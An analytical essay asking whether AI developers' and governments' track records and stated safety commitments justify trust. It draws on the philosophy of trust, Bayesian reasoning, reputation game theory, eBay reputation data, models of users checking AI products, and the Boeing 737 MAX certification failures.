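# Track record and stated commitments as grounds for trust in those who control advanced AI

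## What it means to trust a company or government with a dangerous technology

Trusting a company or government with a dangerous technology means relying on it to keep its commitments when you stand to lose something if it doesn't. People did this with nuclear power stations, chemical plants and passenger aircraft long before they did it with artificial intelligence (AI). A fairly small number of organisations control the equipment, the people at risk cannot inspect it, and the organisations give them two kinds of reason to feel safe. One is a track record, which is the known history of what the organisation did, including the promises it kept or broke and the accidents it reported or hid. The other is a stated commitment, which is a public statement that the organisation will or will not do something. A hope, forecast or target is weaker because it can fail without anyone breaking their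 word.

In AI the organisations are mostly companies, though a government that uses AI in its army or police asks its citizens for the same reliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier AI developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each publishes a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. In most of the rules, the company names a capability, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, describes the level at which it would count as dangerous, and states what protections a model needs if it reaches that level. The same company writes the rules, runs many of the tests and can revise the rules later. The frameworks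 began as voluntary commitments, with no legal penalty of their own for breaking them, and the oldest dates only from 2023.

### What trust adds to reliance

Philosophers who write about trust usually start from a distinction that Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) between trusting people and merely relying on them. Suppose someone has poisoned food at the local shop. The neighbours may have to keep shopping there, and they may be fairly safe, because the new security guards deter poisoners and the shopkeeper is anxious about his profits. They still rely on the shop and the people in it, but they have lost confidence in other people's good will, which for Baier is what turns reliance into trust. This also explains why someone who merely relies on another person can be disappointed but not betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, so if he had slept in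 one morning, he would have made them late without betraying them.

Baier also treated trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and leaves B some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, even if she meant well. The third part is easy to leave out when the subject is a company. "Do you trust OpenAI?" has no sensible answer unless we specify what we are trusting it with, such as customers' data, an honest account of its safety tests, or the decision to hold back a model that would make a lot of money.

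Good will is an awkward criterion for trust, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes objections that good will is unnecessary and that relying on it is insufficient. It seems unnecessary because people trust strangers to behave decently without supposing that the strangers feel anything for them. Relying on it doesn't seem to be enough either, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim.

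In 2014, Katherine Hawley proposed explaining trust in terms of commitment rather than motive. In her view, trusting someone with a task means thinking that she is committed to it and counting on her to keep that commitment. Distrusting her means thinking that she is committed to it but not counting on her to follow through. *Trusting What Ought to Happen* (Tallant 2022) sets out and criticises this account. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* repeats Hawley's example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch because he is bad at judging quantities. Someone who eats his leftovers every day relies on him, but has no complaint if one day there are none. If the two regularly eat together and have discussed tomorrow's meal, the colleague would owe an apology for bringing nothing to share.

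Hawley thought that neither trust nor distrust is appropriate where there is no commitment. Her example is two armed travellers who meet by chance in a lawless desert. Each may predict whether the other will shoot, and whoever shoots does something terrible, but he betrays no one. Similarly, a company that never committed to withholding a dangerous AI model might do great wrong by releasing it without being untrustworthy in that respect. But Hawley allowed that commitments can be implicit or come with a role, and a maker of dangerous things arguably has some even if it writes none down, though a written commitment settles what the company has to answer for.

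Tallant gives a counterexample to Hawley's definition of trust. Elizabeth has ordered dinner for guests who may decide her promotion. When it is too late to make other plans, a friend texts her that the caterer is well-meaning and sincere but incompetent, with a dire track record. She still believes the firm has a commitment to deliver on time, and she still relies on it, so by Hawley's definition she trusts it. But plainly she only hopes it will deliver, and doesn't trust it to. Tallant therefore also requires her to believe that the firm would in fact deliver if called upon. (He also replaces the commitment with an obligation, which matters less for companies that have made their commitments in writing.) The case is useful for thinking about AI because it shows that being sincere about a commitment doesn't make a firm able to meet it.

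Russell Hardin grounded trust in self-interest. On his view, I trust you when I think you want our relationship to continue and therefore count my interests among your own. This "encapsulated interest" account suits companies fairly well, since a corporation can want to keep its customers without being fond of them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats the women on his staff properly because he likes having them around to fantasise about. He wants to keep the relationship going and takes account of enough of their interests to do so, but few people would call him trustworthy. Hawley, as Tallant reports her objection, argued that she need not distrust an honourable opponent who campaigns openly to have her imprisoned, even though he has no wish to serve her interests.

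Hardin's account has a further consequence that seems more important than either counterexample for a company with a dangerous technology. The stronger party's interest in being trustworthy lasts only as long as the relationship is worth something to it. A developer that depends on customers, investors and a government's tolerance has reasons to keep faith with them. It may lose those reasons if it gains a decisive lead over everyone else, and its behaviour while it needed them does not obviously show whether it would.

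It is also unclear whether an organisation can be trustworthy at all, rather than just reliable. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Hawley tentatively argued that people can manage without the idea of a trustworthy organisation and ask only whether a company or public body is reliable. She compared a group's official statement to a reading from a complex machine. Nobody accuses the machine of lying, but people can hold its designers, operators and maintainers responsible for its accuracy, and resent them if they were careless, even without knowing their names. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, took the opposing view that firms and government bodies have wills and so can be trusted. Hawley admitted that a group whose members band together to deceive the public seems untrustworthy, and not just unreliable, if groups can be either.

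This dispute can stay open, because on both views an outsider needs to know how likely the organisation is to do what it said, and who answers for it if it doesn't. But Hawley's view has one practical advantage. Checking up on a friend can destroy trust, as when someone secretly follows a friend's car to make sure he drives straight home. Hawley saw much less of a problem with groups, because treating a group's statements as mere evidence insults nobody unless it insults the people in it. A company that takes a request for an audit as an accusation is therefore expecting to be treated like a friend.

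### Well-placed trust, and what it has to match

Sensible people want to trust where trust is deserved and withhold it where it is not, as O'Neill (2013) argues in *How to trust intelligently*. She calls simply producing more trust a stupid aim, though leaders of institutions often speak as if that were the task. Her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* gives the example of people who had plenty of trust and placed their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff. The Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* adds that misplaced trust is valuable to people who deceive others, which is a reason for caution when a company reports that the public's trust in it has risen. Trust is an attitude of the people who rely on a party, while trustworthiness is a quality of that party, so either can exist without the other.

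O'Neill asked whether the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand. Management researchers commonly use a similar list from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which reviewed earlier work and found three recurring characteristics. Ability is having the skills to perform in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. That condition matters because otherwise a firm that consistently pursued profit at all costs would score high on integrity.

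Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee choosing a mentor who knows the profession thoroughly and has a spotless reputation, but has no particular attachment to the employee. The employee might not confess a serious mistake to this mentor, who could use the information for the company's benefit. A very kind mentor with no grasp of office politics could do the employee just as much damage.

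For an AI developer, ability includes finding a dangerous capability in a model before release and preventing theft of the model. Integrity includes not hiding the result when a test goes badly. Benevolence fits a company least well, because Mayer and colleagues built their model for one individual trusting another at work and warned against shifting between levels of analysis. It is probably better to ask more broadly whether a company's motives, whatever they are, favour keeping a commitment when that requires sacrifice. Trustworthiness in an organisation will therefore have to mean competence, honesty and motivation in this broader sense.

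Evidence of ability, benevolence or integrity is often not evidence of the other two. Brilliant engineering doesn't show that a company is honest, and a frank account of a security failure is evidence for a company's integrity but against its ability. Mayer and colleagues also hypothesized that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from third parties before they have any experience of the other party's benevolence. Most members of the public never get past that early stage with an AI company.

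### How sure is sure enough

Nobody can require certainty before trusting someone because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we would have no need to trust others if we had a guarantee that they would do what we rely on them to do. Diego Gambetta, quoted by Mayer and colleagues, described trusting someone as thinking the probability that they will behave well is "high enough" to consider cooperating with them. The probability required depends on the stakes and can be calculated with simple algebra.

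Let G be the gain from relying on an actor that performs as promised, and L the loss from relying on one that does not, with both counted from zero for not relying at all. Let p be the probability that the actor performs. Reliance then brings, on average,

p × G − (1 − p) × L.

This is better than nothing when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L. Adding p × L to both sides gives p × (G + L) > L, so the rule is to rely only if

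p > L / (G + L).

If the loss from a broken commitment (L) equals the gain from a kept one (G), trusting an actor is worthwhile when the probability that it keeps its word is above 1/2. If L is 99 times G, the threshold rises to 99G / 100G, or 0.99. An actor that keeps its word 98 times in 100 would be reliable enough as a builder or accountant, but trusting it at these stakes gives an average result of 0.98G − 0.02 × 99G, a loss of G. If it keeps its word 99.5 times in 100, the average result is a gain of 0.5G. Whether trust is worthwhile can therefore depend on a difference of one and a half percentage points, which hardly anyone could detect from ordinary experience of a company.

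A person can therefore consistently trust a developer to run a chatbot but not to control something that could kill thousands, on the same evidence about the developer's character. There are two ways to make reliance reasonable. One is to raise p, or to learn that it is higher than one thought, and the other is to reduce L. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance. The insurance doesn't make the teenager a better driver, but it reduces the parent's loss if he drives badly. If a safeguard cut the loss from 99G to 9G, the threshold would fall from 0.99 to 0.90.

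The rule has three limitations. It treats a large loss as the sum of many small ones, but many people would demand more than 0.99 before risking something that no one can undo. It also assumes that the same party bears the gains and the losses. A company and its customers collect much of the gain from a new AI model, while strangers may bear a large part of the loss, so a release can meet the company's threshold but still fall far short of the public's. Finally, the rule assumes that people can choose whether to take the risk. Mayer and colleagues note that people may cooperate without trust because they lack alternatives, and someone who dislikes a developer's plans cannot avoid living in a world with its models. That person can still decide whether to buy from the company, work for it, or vote for laws that constrain it.

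### Conduct or declared aims

Everything then turns on estimating p, and people disagree about where to look.

Some would judge a company or government by its conduct, because a careful company and a reckless one can publish the same paragraph about safety (economists call such statements cheap talk), whereas delaying a profitable product or disclosing an embarrassing accident requires a sacrifice. Conduct also reveals incompetence, which even a sincere promise can't, which is why Elizabeth needed to hear about the caterer's past deliveries. Mayer and colleagues include the consistency of past actions and the match between actions and words in their list of what people judge integrity by, and neither can be assessed until there are actions to examine. Anyone persuaded by Hawley that it is enough to ask whether an organisation is reliable has a further reason to judge by conduct, since past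 conduct is evidence about reliability whether or not organisations can be trustworthy in any deeper sense.

Others would judge by declared aims and constraints, because no one has a record with a technology that does not yet exist. Ability is specific to a domain, and Mayer and colleagues give the example of a skilled analyst whom one would not send to meet an important customer. Years of running chatbots without disaster may be just as poor a guide to how a company would handle a system that could do the work of its whole research staff. Motives may also change, if Hardin is right that they depend on needing other people. A declaration can at least address the future case directly by specifying the capability, the response and the person who decides, and outsiders can object to it before anything has happened. Those who favor this approach can also check today who can overrule the chief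 executive and what the company would lose by breaking its word, so they need not take the declaration on faith. They would look partly for commitment devices, which are arrangements that make this loss large.

The disagreement can affect which developer people trust. Suppose one developer has operated for ten years without incident but refuses to say what it would do with a dangerous model. A younger one has had several embarrassing incidents but has published a detailed plan, with outside directors to enforce it. People who judge by conduct would favour the older company, while those who judge by declared aims and constraints would favour the younger. Which company is the safer choice depends on how closely the coming situation resembles those ten years and on whether the directors could really stop a release. The general arguments for either side do not settle those questions.

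## How past conduct supports a prediction, and where it misleads

Suppose a company has made ten promises and kept all ten, and an outsider who knows nothing else about it wants to estimate the chance that it will keep the next one. Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, gave a rule for this kind of problem. If the company has kept s promises out of n, the chance that it keeps the next is

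(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a developer will keep its next promise by adding 1 to the number of promises kept and 2 to the number made, then dividing the first total by the second. A developer that has kept ten out of ten gets 11/12, or about 92%. The rule assumes that, before the first promise, an outsider thought every rate of promise-keeping between 0 and 100% equally likely. This assumption has the same effect as having already seen one promise kept and one broken, so even a perfect record never produces certainty.

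That may be well short of what a dangerous technology requires. If a broken promise does 99 times as much harm as a kept one does good, relying on a company makes sense only when the probability that it will keep its promise is above 0.99. Under Laplace's rule, a company needs 98 kept promises in a row to reach that figure. The probability also falls quickly when the prediction covers more than one promise. After ten kept promises out of ten, the chance that the company keeps all of the next ten is only 11/21, or about 52%.

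Someone worried about disaster may care less about the best guess at the company's failure rate than about how high that rate could be, given its record. Statisticians use the "rule of three" for this. If no failure has occurred in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A company that fails at rate f gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. Ten clean trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate of nearly 30%, and it takes about 300 to bring the bound down to 1%.

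A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety when the catastrophe in question is rare. Imagine a careless laboratory with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful one with a 0.01% chance. The careless laboratory has a 90.4% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe (0.99¹⁰), and the careful one has a 99.9% chance. Someone who initially thought a laboratory was equally likely to be careful or careless should, after a clean decade, raise their probability that it is careful from 50% to only 52.5%. The change is small because a clean decade is likely at either laboratory, even though the careless one is a hundred times more dangerous.

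This also assumes that outsiders hear about the failures, and AI companies don't report every incident. If outsiders learn of only one failure in five, 300 apparently clean trials leave an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate instead of 1%.

### Cheap promises and costly ones

Laplace's rule counts every kept promise equally. But some promises cost almost nothing to keep, and an opportunist, meaning an actor that keeps its word only when that pays, will keep those too. Bayes' rule can take account of this. We start with the odds that the actor is trustworthy, then multiply them by

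(chance that a trustworthy actor would do this) / (chance that an opportunist would do this).

Suppose an actor has a 50% chance of being trustworthy, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that trustworthy actors keep easy promises, such as publishing an annual report, 99% of the time, and opportunists keep them 95% of the time. Each kept promise then multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. Twenty kept promises multiply the odds by about 2.28, which raises the probability from 50% to 2.28/3.28, or about 70%.

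Suppose we start again with a 50% chance that the actor is trustworthy, but this time it has kept a single costly promise, perhaps to delay a profitable product. If 90% of trustworthy actors and 30% of opportunists would have kept that promise, the odds that the actor is trustworthy rise to 3 to 1, or 75%. The actor would have to keep about 27 easy promises to raise the probability as much.

A broken promise is also stronger evidence than a kept one. If trustworthy actors break an easy-to-keep promise 1% of the time and opportunists 5%, one broken promise divides the odds that an actor is trustworthy by five. If keeping twenty such promises had raised the probability that an actor is trustworthy to 70%, breaking the next would lower it to about 31%.

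Even with a 70% chance that the actor is trustworthy, the chance that it will keep its next promise depends on the kind of promise. After it has kept the twenty easy promises, the chance that it keeps another easy one is about 98%. The chance that it keeps a hard one is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30, or 72%, compared with 60% before it had any record. Laplace's rule would have given 21/22, about 95%, for both, because it doesn't distinguish easy promises from hard ones. Citing a company's long list of kept commitments as a reason to expect a large sacrifice from it makes the same mistake.

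The percentages here are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for a real company, but they help to locate disagreements. Two people can agree on everything a developer has done and still disagree about whether to trust it, because one of them thinks an opportunist would have done the same. They are then disagreeing about the 30%, which depends on how much an opportunist gains from looking trustworthy.

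### What a good name earns

Sales on the auction site eBay provide some unusually direct evidence of that gain. Buyers generally pay first and rely on a stranger to send the goods, and the site shows them a score based on past buyers' ratings of the seller. Sellers with better scores might get higher prices because they write better descriptions or have better stock. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by having one dealer sell under several names. John Swanson, a postcard dealer and co-author, had a net score above 2,000 and just one negative rating. He created seven new accounts with no ratings, prepared matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards, and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which under a new one. He packed and shipped everything with the same care.

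Over 198 usable pairs, the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers were willing to pay the established account 8.1% more because of its history alone. The estimate isn't very precise, since its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 18%. The sums were also small, with an average starting price of $13.13.

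Suppose, crudely, that cheating once gains an opportunistic seller the full price of a lot but permanently loses him the 8.1% premium on later sales. Honesty would then pay better only if he expected more than about twelve further sales at the same price. With fewer sales ahead of him, or one very valuable lot to sell, he would gain more by cheating.

In the second part of the experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints that the goods were not as described. They expected buyers to pay these accounts less, but found no effect over 35 more pairs. Yet complaints did help predict problems. In earlier eBay data that Resnick and colleagues cite, sellers with between 5 and 20 positive ratings had problems in 0.71% of sales if their record was clean, and in 2.50% if it contained one neutral or negative rating. Buyers apparently ignored a sign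 that their risk was more than three times as high. This may be because the auction page then displayed only the net score, so buyers had to click through to find a complaint. The sample was also too small to reliably detect a modest effect.

Among sellers with 500 or more positive ratings, the same data contained no problems in 352 sales by those with clean records or in 306 sales by those with one blemish. By the rule of three, 352 sales without a problem are compatible with a problem rate of up to about 0.85%, which is higher than the rate for sellers with short clean records. So even this sample could not show that sellers with long clean records were safer than those with short ones.

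### Reputation and the last round

Economists have tried to work out when an opportunist will protect a good reputation. Their standard example is a chain store that faces a possible rival in each of its towns, one town after another. If a rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that costs them both money. Fighting early looks sensible because it might deter later rivals.

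Reinhard Selten, a German economist, noticed that this reasoning fails if everyone knows how many towns there are. A textbook chapter, *Reputation and Repeated Games*, works through the case of twenty towns. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market whatever it did before. The rival in the nineteenth town knows this, and knows that fighting it would gain the chain nothing later, so it opens too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so no chain would pay to build a reputation for fighting.

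Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a very small doubt about the chain's preferences restores the value of reputation. In their model the chain earns a (more than 1) in a town where the rival stays out, 0 if it shares the market and −1 if it fights. The rival earns 0 by staying out, b (between 0 and 1) if the chain shares, and b − 1 if the chain fights. The model adds the assumption that rivals see a small probability that the chain is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing. A "weak" chain prefers sharing, but it now has a reason to fight. A strong chain would never share, so sharing even once would reveal that the chain is weak and invite every later rival to open.

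With n towns left, a rival stays out if it believes the chain is strong with probability greater than b^n. If b is 1/2, b^10 is 1/1024, so a believed probability of one in a thousand is enough to keep rivals out while more than ten towns remain.

The effect wears off near the end. If the suspicion starts at one in ten and b is again 1/2, a weak chain would certainly fight any rival until only four towns are left, and from then on it might give in. The rival in the third-last town opens, and if the chain gives in, the last two rivals open too.

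Kreps and Wilson wrote about toughness, but their reasoning also applies to a reputation for keeping promises. A strong chain corresponds to a trustworthy actor that would keep a promise requiring sacrifice anyway, and a weak chain to an opportunist that keeps it to be believed next time. While many rounds remain, both types keep such promises, so the chance that an opportunist does so is close to 100% rather than 30%. Dividing the trustworthy actor's chance by the opportunist's then gives about 1, and the estimate of trustworthiness barely changes. Good conduct distinguishes the two only once the opportunist has some reason to stop keeping its promises.

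Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result starting from a different doubt. In their model, rivals suspect that the firm may be following a simple fixed rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. Milgrom and Roberts point out that if the rivals were certain it was not, past behaviour would be "utterly irrelevant in forecasting future behavior", however long the pattern had lasted. They also found that a firm will pay more for its reputation the longer it expects to use it and the more it cares about later profits. Kreps and Wilson calculated that the weak chain gives in at the first challenge if it values next period's earnings at less than 1/(a + 1) of today's, which is a third when a is 2.

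Kreps and Wilson gave every round the same stakes, but their idea extends easily to real promises, which vary a great deal in how much sacrifice they require. An opportunist keeps a promise as long as the sacrifice is smaller than the future value of being believed. If being believed is worth 10, it will keep twenty promises in a row that each require a sacrifice of 1, but it will break one that requires a sacrifice of 15. Outsiders who saw it keep the first twenty would have learned nothing about what it would do at 15.

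### Actors whose power is growing

A frontier AI developer that is getting more powerful could face both changes at once. Delaying a chatbot by a month means losing a month's sales, but holding back a system that would put the company far ahead of everyone else could mean giving up much more. Meanwhile, being believed may become less valuable as the company comes to need other people less, a concern based on Hardin's account of trust. The company's good record would also come from the period in which, under the reputation models, an opportunist would have behaved well too. The same problem arises with a government that respects the courts while it could still lose an election.

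Many people would reply that this treats a company as a single calculating mind. Companies consist of people with habits, consciences and procedures, most of which persist when the company gets richer. If thousands of employees have always sent new models through a safety review, an executive who wants to skip it has to overrule somebody, and that person may object, resign or talk to a journalist. Milgrom and Roberts's model partly supports this reply. In the model, past conduct helps predict future conduct only because some firms may really follow fixed rules, and a company with strong routines is such a firm, at least for a while.

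There may also be no last round. Selten's argument depends on an end that everyone can foresee, and a company usually hopes to go on indefinitely. Managers leave, but the company's name can stay valuable to their successors. According to a wiki summary of his *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), Kreps later separated the identity that carries a reputation from the entity behind it, so that a reputation can last a long time.

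I don't think these replies remove the problem, but they do help identify which parts of a record to examine. Routines can survive a rise in power, but they can also change under new owners or when a new competitor appears. If a company has never had to give up much to follow a procedure, its record is weak evidence that it would still follow the procedure when that required a large sacrifice. The more useful parts of a record are the occasions when the actor made a real sacrifice to keep its word, even though it was already in the stronger position or thought nobody was watching.

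### When users stop checking

A good record can change the people who rely on it as well. They check less, and Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, take this as their definition of trust. Their evolutionary model has two populations, users and AI developers, and members of each tend to copy whoever is doing well. Developers make either safe products, which cost extra, or unsafe ones, which may bring a penalty. Users choose among five strategies:

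- always adopt the product, without checking
- never adopt it
- check in every round, and adopt only if the developer behaved safely last time
- do the same until the developer has been safe three times running, then keep adopting and check only a quarter of the time
- check in every round until the developer has been unsafe three times running, then stay away and check only a quarter of the time

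In the main simulations, each pair plays ten rounds. Adopting a safe product is worth 4 to the user, while adopting an unsafe one leaves the user 0.8 worse off than not adopting. Any adoption is worth 4 to the developer. Making the product safe lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and the penalty for being unsafe is 0.1.

If a user never checks, a developer earns more from an unsafe product (3.9 a round) than from a safe one (3.5). If the user checks every round and leaves after the first bad one, the unsafe developer earns 3.9 only once in ten rounds, an average of 0.39, which is far less than a safe developer earns. But when developers are safe, users do best by not checking. A user who never checks gets the full 4 a round, one who checks every round loses part of that to checking, and one who checks less after three good rounds loses a little under half as much. So as developers behave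 well, users gradually check less, and unsafe products can become more profitable again.

What happens next depends on the cost of checking. When it was low, all developers in the simulations soon became safe. At a cost of 0.5, they cycled between safe and unsafe behaviour. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage, and users eventually abandoned the technology. Bashir and colleagues also simulated agents that learn by trial and error instead of copying. Safe behaviour was more robust among these agents because some users kept checking, but it still collapsed at a cost of 2 under the basic settings.

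The model also has three simple stable outcomes. In the first, products are unsafe and nobody adopts them. In the second, products are unsafe but everybody adopts them, which requires that users still gain something from an unsafe product and that the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. In the third, products are safe and everybody adopts them without checking. This is stable only if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety, because when no user checks, only the penalty deters developers from making unsafe products.

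These results come from assumptions, not from observing users. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats users and developers as uniform populations, represents regulators by a single number, and leaves out incidents that only some people can see. A more serious limitation for judging a track record is that each developer is either safe or unsafe in all ten rounds with a user. The model therefore excludes the opportunist Kreps and Wilson described, who behaves well until others stop checking. Including one would presumably make relaxing after three good rounds look much worse. The model also covers only small harms that a user can walk away from, not catastrophes.

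Ordinary users can't inspect an AI model, so they depend on others to check it and keep the record. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) modelled journalists in this role. It found that media coverage could push developers towards safety, but not if the reports were too unreliable or if good information or safety cost too much.

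Whoever keeps a track record may gain from making it look better than it is. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models a marketplace that rates its sellers and takes a commission on each sale. The marketplace earns more when it labels some bad sellers as good, because they then sell more, as long as buyers don't lose all confidence in the ratings. That limit can still allow a lot of inflation. An evaluator that depends on AI companies for its income could be similarly tempted to overrate them.

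### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, but it let Boeing, a manufacturer with a long record, do part of the checking. The FAA authorises some employees of manufacturers to review designs and test results on its behalf, while the company pays their salaries. This arrangement is reasonable because the engineers who design an aircraft usually know it better than anyone at the regulator, and Boeing was building airliners before the FAA existed.

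The 737 MAX benefited from its predecessors' history too. The FAA approved the first model in March 2017 with an amended certificate, which covers changes to a design the agency has already approved. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737. But it had software that the previous generation of 737 airliners lacked, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A reading from a single sensor could cause MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

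The new aircraft also had its own clean record, with no fatal crash for more than a year. In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS, and the pilots could not regain control.

After an 18-month investigation, the House committee blamed both Boeing and its regulator, the FAA, in its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the main factors, which include production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, and conflicted representation by Boeing employees acting for the FAA. One faulty assumption concerned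 how quickly pilots would respond, according to Business Jet Traveler.

The committee also found that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and 737 MAX pilots "in several critical instances", as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports. The company concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots, so they could not have known what was pushing the nose down. Some people inside Boeing had raised concerns about the system, but the company dismissed these concerns or dealt with them inadequately, according to AirInsight's (2020) summary of the findings. The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient".

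The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, which Republicans on the committee called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly. That is a reason for some caution about how it divides the blame between managers, engineers and regulators, but less reason to doubt that pilots were unaware of MCAS.

The case doesn't fit the reputation models neatly. Boeing was not near a last round, since it had decades of aircraft still to sell, and the crashes cost it billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). If it had calculated correctly, it would have protected its reputation. It seems more likely that people under pressure to finish on time underestimated the danger and kept quiet about things that would have slowed them down. A valuable reputation can only restrain people who see that they are putting it at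 risk.

Even if everyone had been honest, Boeing's record would have had another weakness as evidence. Earlier Boeing aircraft had been safe partly because the FAA examined the company's work. A regulator that examines less because of such a record removes one of the causes of that record.

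## What a promise adds to the evidence

A record covers only past conduct, so anyone deciding whether to rely on a company next year also has to decide how much weight to give its promises. Bayes' rule applies to statements as well as conduct. If 95% of trustworthy companies would announce that they take safety seriously, and 95% of opportunists would too, the announcement doesn't change the odds that a company is trustworthy, even if it is sincere.

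### When words alone carry information

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or by later contradicting. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that its value depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's. In the paper's model, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. When each does the best it can given what the other is doing, the sender in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

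Suppose a company knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the public knows only that every value is equally likely. The public chooses a level of precaution and wants it to match the danger. The company wants some precaution, since a disaster would ruin it, but always 10 points less than the public wants. It can't credibly give an exact figure, because if people believed exact figures, a company whose model rated 50 would report 40.

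A company can still credibly say "low" or "high" if everyone understands "low" to mean anything below 70. The public chooses precautions of 35, the middle of that range, when it hears "low", and 85 when it hears "high". A company whose model is at exactly 70 would like precautions of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. A company with a safer model prefers 35 and one with a more dangerous model prefers 85, so neither has a reason to lie. But people learn rather little from "low", since it covers models that need twice the precaution they will get.

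A larger conflict of interest makes this worse. If the company wanted 25 points less precaution than the public, the cutoff would rise to 100 and the company would call every model "low". According to the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a speaker can reveal everything if the two sides want exactly the same thing, but may as well send a meaningless message if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

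An AI developer is somewhere in between, depending on the subject. It would suffer badly if someone stole its best model, so people can take its warnings about thieves fairly seriously. They have less reason to believe its claim that its next product is safe to sell. An admission of danger would usually be more informative than an assurance of safety, but some customers and investors may take "dangerous" to mean "powerful", which gives the company a reason to exaggerate the danger.

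*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where speakers can lie without penalty, to verifiable disclosure, where they can withhold information but cannot lie. Under verifiable disclosure, a company with good test results would publish them, so listeners can assume the worst of one that doesn't. Most corporate statements fall between these ends, since a company can lie but risks something by doing so.

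### Acts that are hard to fake

In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence explained how doing something that takes money or effort can make a claim believable. In his example, employers can't see how able an applicant is, but a degree can show it even if the course teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find studying easier. This kind of act, called a costly signal, works when being believed is worth the money or effort to a trustworthy actor but not to an untrustworthy one.

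Suppose being trusted is worth $50 million to any AI company. An outside audit would cost a careful company $20 million in delays and a careless one $80 million, because the careless company would also have to fix what the auditors found. Only the careful company would volunteer, so volunteering is evidence of care. A $20 million donation to safety research would be much weaker evidence, because it would cost both companies the same and either would gain by making it. The audit would also stop distinguishing them if being trusted became worth $100 million, because the careless company would then volunteer too, though the public would still benefit from the repairs.

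A commitment device, by contrast, changes what is worth doing, even for an opportunist. Thomas Schelling, another economist, imagined a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise not to, but the promise would be worthless once he was free. He needs some way to bind himself, perhaps by giving the kidnapper evidence of a crime of his own. Being able to limit his own choices helps him, and Schelling made the same point about corporations, which benefit from being open to lawsuits because it lets other people believe their promises.

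### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose breaking a promise brings a company a gain g, outsiders detect the breach with probability d, and the company then suffers a penalty F. A company that cares only about money expects to make g − d × F by breaking the promise, compared with nothing for keeping it. It will keep its word only if

g < d × F.

If a company would gain $100 million by breaking its promise and outsiders have a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty has to be more than $100 million / 0.5, or $200 million, to make cheating unprofitable. With a penalty of $150 million, the company would still expect to make $25 million by cheating. If the chance of detection were 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion, while at 80% anything above $125 million would be enough. Better inspection therefore lets a much smaller penalty deter cheating.

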